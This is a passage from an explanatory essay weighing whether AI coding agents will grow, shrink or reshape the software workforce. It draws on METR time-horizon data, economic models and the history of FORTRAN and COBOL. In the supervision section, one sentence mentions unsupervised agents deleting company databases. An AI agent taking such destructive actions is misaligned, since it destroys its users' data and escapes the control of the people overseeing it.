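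Brooks wrote about productivity, not jobs, but a limit on productivity gains would support the case for growth. In the hundred-project company, doubling productivity raises employment by 50 percent, because the company builds three times as many projects with half the labour on each. A tenfold gain cuts employment by 54 percent, because the company runs out of projects worth building.

The ceiling holds only for tools that don't help with the essential work. Brooks dismissed AI as a route to a tenfold gain, but in 1986 AI meant tools like speech recognition and programs that applied experts' rules of thumb. Brooks reasoned that the hard part of building software is deciding what to say, so help with saying it can't achieve much. An agent that reads customers' complaints and proposes how returns should work helps with the decision. The boundary of the essential work may also have moved already,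 since Brooks counted design as essential, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor place it in the layer that AI has largely compressed.

### Would better models remove the limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than "capability limitations", but some of their explanations do involve such limitations.

People who expect the software workforce to grow say that deciding what to build is hard to automate because it requires thinking about users' needs, the market, a company's priorities and sometimes regulation. This difficulty is largely a matter of capability, and a model could get better at all of these. They answer that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and the advantage moves to harder decisions that people still make. They see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex. But this assumes that people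 will always be better than AI at some harder decisions. If they weren't, a company that relied on human judgment would differ from its competitors only in making worse decisions.

Even then, clients would still have to make some of the decisions, because only they can judge how much they value each option. Brooks observed that clients do not know what they want until they have tried a version of it, and he considered helping them work this out the most important service that software builders perform. If an agent can produce a new version in minutes, clients might be able to work it out themselves without paying a developer to help.

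Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument for checking code on the limits of today's AI. They say it is so unreliable that shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a company's survival. More reliable models would weaken that argument.

A court can still hold a company or a person liable for the result however good the model is, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law, policy and professional norms. This part of their case would survive any improvement in AI. But governments and companies could choose differently, so it supports a prediction about jobs only to the extent that they keep people accountable.

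The need for accountability also does little to determine how many developers will be employed. A rule that an engineer must approve every change to a payment system does not limit how many changes one engineer may approve. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future developer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. A building site needs its crane operator, but it needs far fewer people than it would to lift the same loads by hand. How many jobs accountability protects will depend on how closely developers must examine what they approve and how much more software people want.

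Critics object that companies will not keep paying for close supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases make the news because such carelessness is rare. But they acknowledge that nobody has good data on whether poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes work is increasing, and call this one of the most critical knowledge gaps.

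## The case that the workforce will shrink

People who expect fewer software jobs can agree that the world wants far more software than it has, but they think machines will do the extra work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known forecasts of this kind, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens to pay once computers can do every kind of work. Restrepo, who developed the task framework with Acemoglu, makes no forecast for software, but the model shows what full automation would mean for a developer.

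### How the forecasts have fared

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and how its parts fit together, and AI would make them more productive for a while. Eventually, he said, AI would take over those decisions too.

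The deadline for the 90 percent forecast passed in September 2025. The next month Amodei said that Anthropic and some companies it worked with had reached that share, but others had not. In April 2026 the chief executive of Snap, which makes Snapchat, put AI's share of the company's new code at 65 percent, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecast was right about the direction but too early for the industry as a whole. Such percentages also depend on what a company counts. In the SWE-chat sessions, only 44 percent of the code that agents produced survived into developers' commits, so a company that counts all the code agents write would report a much higher share than one that counts only what developers keep.

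In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The forecast could come true as late as May 2030, though the number of US software developers was still growing in mid-2026.

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have held up better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. At the time, the best measured model could complete tasks of about five hours at that rate. By March another model had reached roughly 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's figure for November was 27 hours, close to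 the original forecast, though METR had switched to harder tasks.

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal by its own measurements and now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

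### When agents take over the next stages

Autocomplete made developers faster, but each additional feature still needed a developer, so more demand for software meant more demand for developers. Agents can weaken this link. Demirer and colleagues expect people to be less of a bottleneck if future models write code that needs less review or take over later stages of development. For example, one agent might turn customers' complaints into a design, a second might write the code, and a third might check it.

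Suppose a feature for an online shop takes ten hours of human work at $100 an hour, and shops buy 100 such features a year. Agents then take over a growing share of the work, at a computing cost of $100 per feature. Demand is very elastic, with a price elasticity of 2, so halving the price quadruples sales.

| Human hours per feature | Price | Features sold | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
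| 10 (no agents) | $1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | $200 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | $110 | 8,264 | 826 |
| 0.01 | $101 | 9,803 | 98 |

Employment first rises to two and a half times its old level, then falls to less than a tenth of that level, because the price cannot fall below the computing cost.

This result depends on computing costs staying constant. If they fell to $10 by the time human work was down to six minutes, the price would be $20, shops would buy 250,000 features, and total human hours would be 25 times the starting level. It is hard to believe that demand would stay elastic through a 2,500-fold rise in sales, given what happened to cloth and steel. Still, this version of the shrinking case requires human hours per feature to fall faster than the cost of computing, and Narayanan and Kapoor in effect deny that they will. If people must keep deciding what to build and taking responsibility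 for the result, the hours stop falling somewhere near the top of the table.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

How quickly agents are moving towards the bottom of the table is an empirical question, and the measure that people cite most often is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

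P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can do. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. The pace has picked up. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 6.5 months since 2019 and every 4.3 months since 2023. A 27-hour task takes more than three working days, enough to include design, testing and repairs as well as writing code, so the measure bears on whether agents can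 take over several stages at once.

METR does not read its chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it as one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. A developer who knows the code would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of that developer's work. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas much of a developer's job is finding out what the instructions should be. A model's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

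Models do worse at work that takes judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving here too, and METR rated the newer ones' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

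The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger who reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so models' horizons could grow through that range with little gain in ability. The best models passed that range before the spring of 2025, however, and all the growth since then has come at lengths where longer tasks are harder.

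The more serious doubt is whether agents perform as well on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). The first figure suggests a 50 percent horizon of around three hours on the company's own research, roughly a tenth of METR's number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that no tested model met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

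If time horizons on real work double as fast as METR's, a tenfold gap between the two delays AI's progress on real work by only a year. The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work grow more slowly. Naam looks at the longest tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend gave 26.7 hours for the start of September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, implying estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. Four months is a short record, and, as Naam discusses, some of the tasks that employees tried may have been impossible for anyone. But if the slower growth continues, AI will take much longer to handle developers' longer tasks than METR's chart suggests.

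### When computing power can do everything

Restrepo's model skips the question of when and asks what happens afterwards. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers. Any kind of work can then come from people, from computing power ("compute"), or from both:

X = L + Q / α

X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to the work, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually settles at a finite value for every kind of work and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

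Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work (called "accessory" in an earlier draft, *We Won't Be Missed*, 2025). The economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing. Energy, logistics and science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo's tentative examples include crafts, hospitality, design and customer support.

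In the model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. If only people could do one kind of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy expanded. It would become so valuable that spending compute on it would pay. From then on, a worker in a bottleneck job earns

W = A × CEU

where A is the output that one more unit of compute would produce, and CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding task the worker's skill covers. People are paid for the compute they save. Supplementary jobs that stay with people pay less than this, because otherwise it would be worth automating them.

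The median US developer earns about $65 an hour. If replicating an hour of that work takes $100 of compute, employers will hire the developer. If it takes $40, the developer has to accept $40 or move to work that is harder to replicate. Nobody in the model becomes unemployed, so the size of the software workforce depends on whether developers can do other work that costs more to replicate. Those who can will leave, and the rest will stay at lower pay. Headcount would collapse if developers could leave, but would not change if they couldn't.

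The split between bottleneck and supplementary work offers developers little protection. Power grids, payments and research all run on software, so much software work is probably bottleneck work. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough, though Fortune (2026) summarised this as the paper's argument. The jobs that escape this way have wages below the cost of automating them.

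In the model, workers' total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because workers as a group could always go on producing in the old way, and competition keeps their pay from falling below what they would earn by doing so. This holds if labour and compute are the only scarce resources, and it doesn't protect wages in any one occupation. Labour's share of national income still falls towards zero, because compute keeps growing while the number of people does not.

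This may take a long time because computing power is limited. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. By that measure, they could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the number of developers in the United States. The comparison is crude because coding agents don't need to imitate a whole brain, but compute is still expensive enough to matter. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to pay about 44 developers at the US median.

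If compute is scarce, the transition would be gradual. Wages in an occupation would dip as computers took over some of its tasks, and workers would have time to move to others. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is finding the right algorithms, the change would come in jumps. People who do the last tasks that AI cannot handle would earn a large premium because everything else depends on them, then lose it suddenly once AI can do those tasks too. Rising pay for experienced developers therefore wouldn't rule out a sharp fall later.

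In Restrepo's model, a preference for human service raises the cost of replacing people but doesn't rule it out. Someone who wants a human therapist might accept an AI system if it used enough compute to be far better. That argument doesn't cover legal duties, so it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about accountability.

### Software made by other professions

The profession could also shrink while people spend more hours than ever making software, because people in other jobs may put in those hours. An accountant who wanted a tool to match invoices with payments once had to ask the IT department and wait. Now the accountant can describe the tool to a coding agent and have a working version the same day. If ten million office workers each spent two hours a week this way, they would put in as much time as half a million full-time developers.

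People had the same hope for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that "it never happened". The precedent is weaker than it looks. FORTRAN spared its users from writing machine instructions, COBOL used English words, and SQL let people ask for records without spelling out how to find them, but users still had to state every rule exactly. An accountant writing COBOL had to think, unprompted, of the customer who pays the same invoice twice. An agent can ask about that customer, propose a rule and test it on last year's invoices. If the real barrier was judgment, the precedent applies to agents only if they can't supply that judgment, and we can't determine that from the history of programming languages.

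Spreadsheets, which reached personal computers in 1979, let millions of office workers build calculations that would otherwise have needed a program. The number of programmers kept growing, probably because few companies would have hired anyone to write those programs. The spreadsheet is a better precedent for optimists than FORTRAN, but it applies only as long as people outside the profession stick to small jobs. Coding agents can also build the databases, customer accounts and payment pages that companies now pay developers to make.

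People who aren't developers are less able to keep such systems safe and running. In SWE-chat, commits from "vibe coding", where the user accepts an agent's code without reviewing it, introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of commits by people alone. A company might reasonably let its accountants build their own invoice tools but not its payroll system. The number of jobs at risk would then depend on how many developers spend their time on small internal tools, which the occupational statistics do not record.

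### How soon

Even people who expect full automation disagree by a decade or more about when it will come. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks after that piece appeared, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

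The two forecasts differ in scope. Full automation includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, so someone who expects it in 2040 can expect software work to be automated years earlier. Erdil's date is therefore closer to a latest date for automating software development than to a prediction of when that will happen.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI will speed up its own development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges that AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Even without such acceleration, the date depends heavily on the starting horizon and how fast it grows. The table shows when models would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

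| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks) | late 2028 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| 3 hours (rough figure for OpenAI's research tasks) | late 2029 | late 2031 | spring 2036 |

Changing the doubling time moves these dates much more than the tenfold difference in starting point does. Even at 2,000 hours, a model would fail half the time, so an employer would need someone to notice the failures. The dates are better read as estimates of when agents could attempt projects that now take a developer a year. Whether companies would then employ fewer developers depends on how much human checking each project still needs.

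## The case that its make-up changes more than its size

Checking an agent's work takes different skills from writing code, and the people who do it may have different job titles and employers. The software workforce could therefore stay about the same size while its jobs change a great deal. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that aggregate predictions about "programmers" are misguided, because the same tool can make a senior engineer's skills more valuable and a junior engineer's less valuable. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, add that a job can survive the automation of one of its tasks if the tasks are hard to separate.

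Neither paper forecasts how many developers there will be. The claim that the total will hold steady needs separate support, such as evidence that demand for software will grow about as fast as productivity.

### How losing a task changes an occupation

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that require different levels of expertise. They assume that a worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it. In their model, workers no longer need the expertise for a task once a machine can do it, but each worker must do all the remaining tasks, so the hardest of these determines who can enter the occupation.

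Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 100, and people's expertise is spread evenly over the same range. A senior developer's hardest task, designing how the parts of a program fit together, is at level 80, so a fifth of people could do the job. A junior developer's hardest task, writing routine functions, is at level 50, so half of people could do that job. The rest of the junior job, such as passing on customers' complaints, takes no special expertise.

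Coding agents then learn to do the tasks up to level 50. The senior job loses its easier parts but still requires someone at level 80. That person now spends more of the week on work few others can do, so senior pay rises. The junior job loses everything that made it hard. Anyone can do what is left, so more people enter and junior pay falls.

Pay and employment therefore move in opposite directions, whereas an ordinary fall in demand lowers both. In the model, employment in an occupation jumps when machines take over its last expert task and the job becomes easier, then slowly declines as automation makes other, more productive occupations easy to enter.

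The model assumes a fixed number of workers, all employed, and elastic demand for each occupation's output. It predicts how one occupation fares relative to others, so its results don't establish the size of the software workforce as a whole.

### The test on four decades of jobs

Autor and Thompson's main example is two office jobs that computers changed at the same time. Accounting software automated filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Scanners and inventory systems automated tracking and price calculations, leaving inventory clerks mainly with counting and stocking.

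| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 US occupations from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks that had disappeared or been added. They rated each task's expertise by its vocabulary, assuming that rare words used mostly in one field signal specialist knowledge. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18 percent. Holding the number of tasks constant, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5 percent lower employment over a decade.

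The evidence on wages is stronger than the evidence on jobs. In another test, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Wages rose where those tasks had been the easy part of the job and fell where they had been the hard part. They found a clear effect on employment only after dropping four occupations in which it had collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators. They acknowledge that these cases conflict with the model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. If coding agents eventually leave developers with no such tasks, telephone operators will be a better precedent for them than either kind of clerk.

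Autor and Thompson accept limited demand as a plausible alternative explanation for what happened to the accounting clerks. Companies have only so many accounts to reconcile, so rising productivity may have satisfied demand, as it did for cotton cloth.

### Is coding the hard part of the job?

The effect of automating coding tasks depends on an engineer's seniority. For senior engineers, Autor and Thompson count boilerplate, looking up syntax and routine debugging as relatively inexpert work, and expect pay to rise as AI takes it over. For juniors, writing working code was the main skill they could offer employers. Autor and Thompson predict lower entry-level pay but possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field.

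Early evidence fits the first prediction better than the second. Raymond and Dillon found that firms adopting GitHub Copilot kept hiring experienced software engineers at the same rate but became choosier. The new hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. The firms cut junior hiring by roughly 40 percent, although the model would predict more entrants.

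The newcomers may be joining smaller firms or working under other titles. AI may also have added a hard task to the junior job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that when AI carries out a series of steps, the worker needs only the skill to check the final result. In the example above, if checking an agent's code takes expertise at level 30, 70 percent of people could do the junior job, up from half, but if it takes level 70, only 30 percent could. Whether coding agents open the profession to beginners or close it may depend on how hard it is to check code compared with writing it.

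A workforce made up mostly of experienced people also needs a way for new workers to gain experience. Autor and Thompson point out that firms can't all hire workers who gained theirs at other firms. They expect apprenticeships or something like medical residencies to provide it if entry-level jobs disappear, though some of these arrangements are unpaid or charge the trainee.

The effect can also reverse within a single occupation. Inventory systems first removed the expert parts of warehouse work, and robots may now remove the simple parts, which would leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. Developers could see the opposite order if agents take over boilerplate first and design later.

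### Jobs that hold together and jobs that come apart

Autor and Thompson assume that one person must do all the remaining tasks in a job. Garicano and colleagues ask when that is true. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or do it alone, leaving a person to do the other. In a "weak bundle", the tasks are easy to separate, so AI takes over one and the job narrows to the other. Workers then lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a "strong bundle", the tasks are hard to separate, so AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing them.

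Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, lists some reasons tasks stay bundled in one job. The tasks may need to be coordinated, doing one may teach the worker something useful for another, or their results may be hard to measure separately. All of these occur in software. A developer who built an online shop's checkout has a head start in working out why orders are failing. If customers get the wrong discount, it can be hard to tell whether the specification or the code was at fault, so the shop has a reason to make one person responsible for both.

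Other software jobs are weak bundles, with tasks that are easy to separate. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano includes a coder writing a function in a well-specified program among the jobs where AI can already begin to work alone. The division between weak and strong bundles is therefore roughly the one between programmers, whose occupation was declining long before AI, and developers, who also decide what the program should do.

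Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means the two are mostly complements. But different people can do complementary tasks, just as different companies make a car's engine and its tyres.

AI may also lead firms to unbundle the tasks that make up a job. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, firms combine tasks partly to avoid paying a skilled worker to wait while work passes from one person to another. Once AI does the skilled part, the remaining worker is paid less, so waiting costs the firm less and it has less reason to keep the tasks together. Garicano considers this unbundling a bigger threat than automation, because it leaves "shells of jobs" that many people can do for little pay.

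Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling tasks can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. At the online shop, a senior developer who used to give the tests to a junior might give them to an agent instead and keep everything else.

The number of developer jobs depends on whether demand for software grows as fast as developers' productivity, however tightly their tasks are bundled.

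### Who employs the developers

The typical American coder does not work for a famous technology company. Crane and Soto found that about 40 percent of coders work in computer systems design and related services, which is largely contract work, and that the rest are widely dispersed across industries. (The 29 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook covers a narrower group of occupations.)

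Some of this contract work may well move into the businesses that pay for it. A contract usually has to state what the contractor will deliver, so much of the deciding is already separate from the coding. A client can keep making those decisions and give the coding to an agent. Garicano expects the scarcest people in the near term to be those who understand an organisation's workflows, the AI tools and the people involved, and a company's own staff start out knowing the workflows and the people. Raymond and Dillon's results on offshore hiring are consistent with this. Firms that adopted Copilot did not shift hiring towards India, their main offshore engineering hub, and hiring there seems to have slowed somewhat more than at headquarters.

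The main argument against such a shift is that many businesses don't have enough work for a full-time developer. Suppose a small manufacturer buys 400 hours of contract development a year. If agents halve the hours each project takes, the same projects take 200 hours, and the company has even less reason to hire a developer. It would need ten times as many projects to fill a full-time job of 2,000 hours a year.

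AI can also make outside contractors more useful. Gans shows that job boundaries can change even if AI only reduces the context lost when work passes between people. If an agent can explain a client's ten-year-old code to a contractor in an afternoon, the client's own developers lose part of their advantage. Large companies with a steady supply of projects therefore seem more likely than small ones to bring the work in-house.

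### How to tell the three views apart

The simplest versions of the three views predict different patterns in the data.

| | Growth | Contraction | Change of make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, compared with a world without AI | higher | lower | about the same |
| Junior and senior employment | both higher | both lower, perhaps juniors first | change in different directions |
| Pay and employment within a group | rise together | fall together | move in opposite directions |
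| Content of jobs that survive | more of the same work | less for people to do | different tasks and requirements |

Pay is the most distinctive test, but average pay across the profession can mislead. Suppose a firm pays juniors $80,000 and seniors $150,000, and goes from 40 juniors and 60 seniors to 30 and 70. Average pay rises from $122,000 to $129,000 even though nobody got a raise. A proper test has to track junior and senior pay separately, and ideally track pay for people with the same experience.

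Counting job titles misses changes in the work itself. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million US job postings from 2021 to mid-2025 and measured the share of tasks in each posting that AI could speed up. The average share later fell. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs advertised accounted for 52 percent of the decline, and changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs accounted for 39 percent. The data cover the whole economy, and the breakdown does not show that AI caused either change. It does suggest that a developer's job can change substantially while the title stays the same.

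A steady headcount over one year is also weak evidence that the workforce will stay the same size. Raymond and Dillon found no change in technical headcount a year after firms became more likely to adopt Copilot. But the firms that adopted it because of a scheduled contract review made about 16 fewer technical hires a quarter, a drop too small to show up in a year's headcount at companies averaging 8,000 employees. If that continued for five years and people kept leaving at the same rate, each firm would have about 320 fewer technical workers than it would otherwise have had.

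A contraction that starts with juniors would at first look like a change of make-up. Autor and Thompson note that in chess and Go, teams of people and machines briefly beat either alone, until machines played better without human help. We can tell the two apart only once agents can do much of what senior developers do now. If the workforce is changing more in make-up than in size, senior employment should hold up even then, because the work will have moved to new tasks that people still do better.

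## What happened to employment after earlier programming tools

Programmers have had tools that write part of their code since the early 1950s. Promoters of several of these tools expected companies to need fewer programmers, yet the number of people making software kept rising. People who expect AI to create software jobs often cite this history. It does show that cheaper code doesn't have to shrink the workforce. It is weaker evidence that the tools created the jobs, because computers were spreading through the economy at the same time. Some computer occupations also disappeared during this period.

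### From coding clerks to FORTRAN

The first programmers wrote a computer's instructions as numbers. Assemblers let them write short words for operations and names for places in memory, and converted both into numbers. Some companies paid people to do similar work by hand. *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958) lists "coding clerk" as a separate job. A systems analyst planned an operation in outline, a programmer wrote detailed instructions, and the coding clerk translated them into machine code. Many companies had no coding clerks even then, because their programmers did this work too.

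John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, the first widely used programming language that resembled mathematics. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that some promoters of earlier systems claimed they had "almost human abilities" to understand what users needed. Most of these systems were clumsy and slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and programmers concluded that no machine could write efficient programs. There was a strong incentive to try, because programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer.

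In April 1957, IBM released FORTRAN with a compiler, a program that turned formulas and commands into machine instructions. IBM (1954) had predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and more than halve the cost of solving a problem. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler produced about 1,000 machine instructions from it, which the programmer thought might have taken three days to write by hand. The team acknowledged that a single example chosen by a system's own makers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

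Better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming firm that kept careful cost records. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reports that a debugged instruction cost the firm about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as without it. This fourfold gain did not end programming, though it was much larger than the 15 to 60 percent gains that studies of AI at work typically find.

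FORTRAN could have reduced the number of programmers. Programming and debugging made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so cutting their cost by three-quarters made the whole job 38 to 56 percent cheaper. If programmers' hours fell by as much, each problem needed only a quarter of the time it had taken them before. Customers would then have had to bring four times as many problems to keep the same number of programmers busy, which would require a price elasticity of demand between about 1.7 and 3.

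The research laboratories of General Motors were an early user of FORTRAN. Ryckman, who supervised computer operations there, recalls in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN cut coding effort by a factor of five to ten. The computing workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have without FORTRAN. Three times as much new work at a fifth to a tenth of the effort would have meant 40 to 70 percent less coding. But the programs also became larger and more complex, so direct comparisons soon stopped making sense.

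Much of the new work at General Motors came from outside the laboratories' group of 15 to 20 full-time programmers, as other staff took classes and wrote their own programs. FORTRAN did open programming to other professions there, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying it never did. The number of professional programmers in the country still grew.

### Tools for people who couldn't program

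COBOL, which a committee of computer makers and users designed in 1959, brought compilers to business. A company could describe its records and calculations in English-like sentences and move a program to another maker's computer without rewriting all of it. COBOL became the main language of a new corporate profession, although its supporters had hoped that managers would be able to read programs and perhaps write them. In *Computer Manpower Outlook*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974) found that the number of people in computer jobs more than quadrupled during the 1960s.

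Forecasters expected programmer employment to grow more slowly in the 1970s because easier languages and packaged programs would let users deal with computers more directly and "moderate the employment demand for programmers". Even so, they projected that the number of programmers and systems analysts would rise by almost half between 1970 and 1980. That projection was probably too low. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, puts growth over the decade at 74 percent for a wider group of information technology (IT) occupations.

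Fourth-generation languages spread in the late 1970s and 1980s. A user stated what a report should contain, such as unpaid invoices by region, and the software worked out the steps to produce it. The consultant James Martin titled his book about such tools *Application Development Without Programmers*. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools generated code from diagrams of a company's data and procedures. Many CASE products had faded by the late 1990s, partly because a diagram that fully determines a program is about as hard to get right as the program itself. Query languages such as SQL survived, largely as tools for developers. IT employment almost doubled in the 1980s and more than doubled in the 1990s.

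Packaged software may have expanded computer employment as a whole while moving some of it out of the software workforce. Packages remove whole programming projects. When a thousand companies buy the same accounting package, one team does what a thousand teams might have done. But companies also bought packages for work they would never have paid anyone to program, and they needed people to install and support them. Computer support specialists, few of whom make software, had no separate Census Bureau category in 1990. By 2014 there were about 570,000 of them, more than there were programmers.

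Open-source software, which anyone can use and change for free, saved developers from rewriting common components such as web servers and databases. Some software companies warned that it would undercut paid development. Open-source software spread from the late 1990s through the 2000s, a period that included both the fastest and the slowest growth in IT employment since 1970. The collapse of the technology bubble in 2000 is a more obvious reason for the slowdown than open-source software.

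Cloud services, which Amazon began selling on a large scale in 2006, let companies rent computers instead of buying and running their own. This threatened the jobs of system administrators more than those of developers. Beckhusen's percentages imply about 205,000 network and system administrators in 2014, and Crane and Soto's imply about 215,000 in 2022. Over the same years the number of developers rose from 1.1 million to about 2.2 million, although the figures come from different surveys and officials revised the occupational codes in between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of administrators would fall by 2.6 percent between 2023 and 2033, while the number of developers would grow by 17.9 percent.

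The number of developers also rose during the 2010s, when low-code tools became popular, which let office staff assemble simple applications from ready-made parts. Vendors promised that these staff would become "citizen developers", much as COBOL's supporters had hoped that managers would be able to program.

### Counting the workforce since 1960

The Census Bureau first listed computer occupations in 1970 and has revised the list several times. No single series runs from 1960 to 2022, so the table combines three. The early figures come from Critchlow and colleagues, those for 1970 to 2014 from Beckhusen, and the last from Crane and Soto.

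| Year | Workers | Yearly growth since previous count | Computer occupations on the census list | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | under 190,000 | | none | computer jobs, including keypunch operators and repairers |
| 1970 | 765,000 | about 15% | 3 | the same |
| *New definition* | | | | |
| 1970 | 450,000 | | 3 | IT occupations as defined in 2010 |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 5.7% | 2 | the same |
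| 1990 | 1.5 million | 6.7% | 2 | the same |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 8.5% | 8 | the same |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 1.6% | 12 | the same |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 3.6% | 12 | the same |
| *New definition* | | | | |
| 2022 | 5.8 million | | | occupations that involve a lot of coding |

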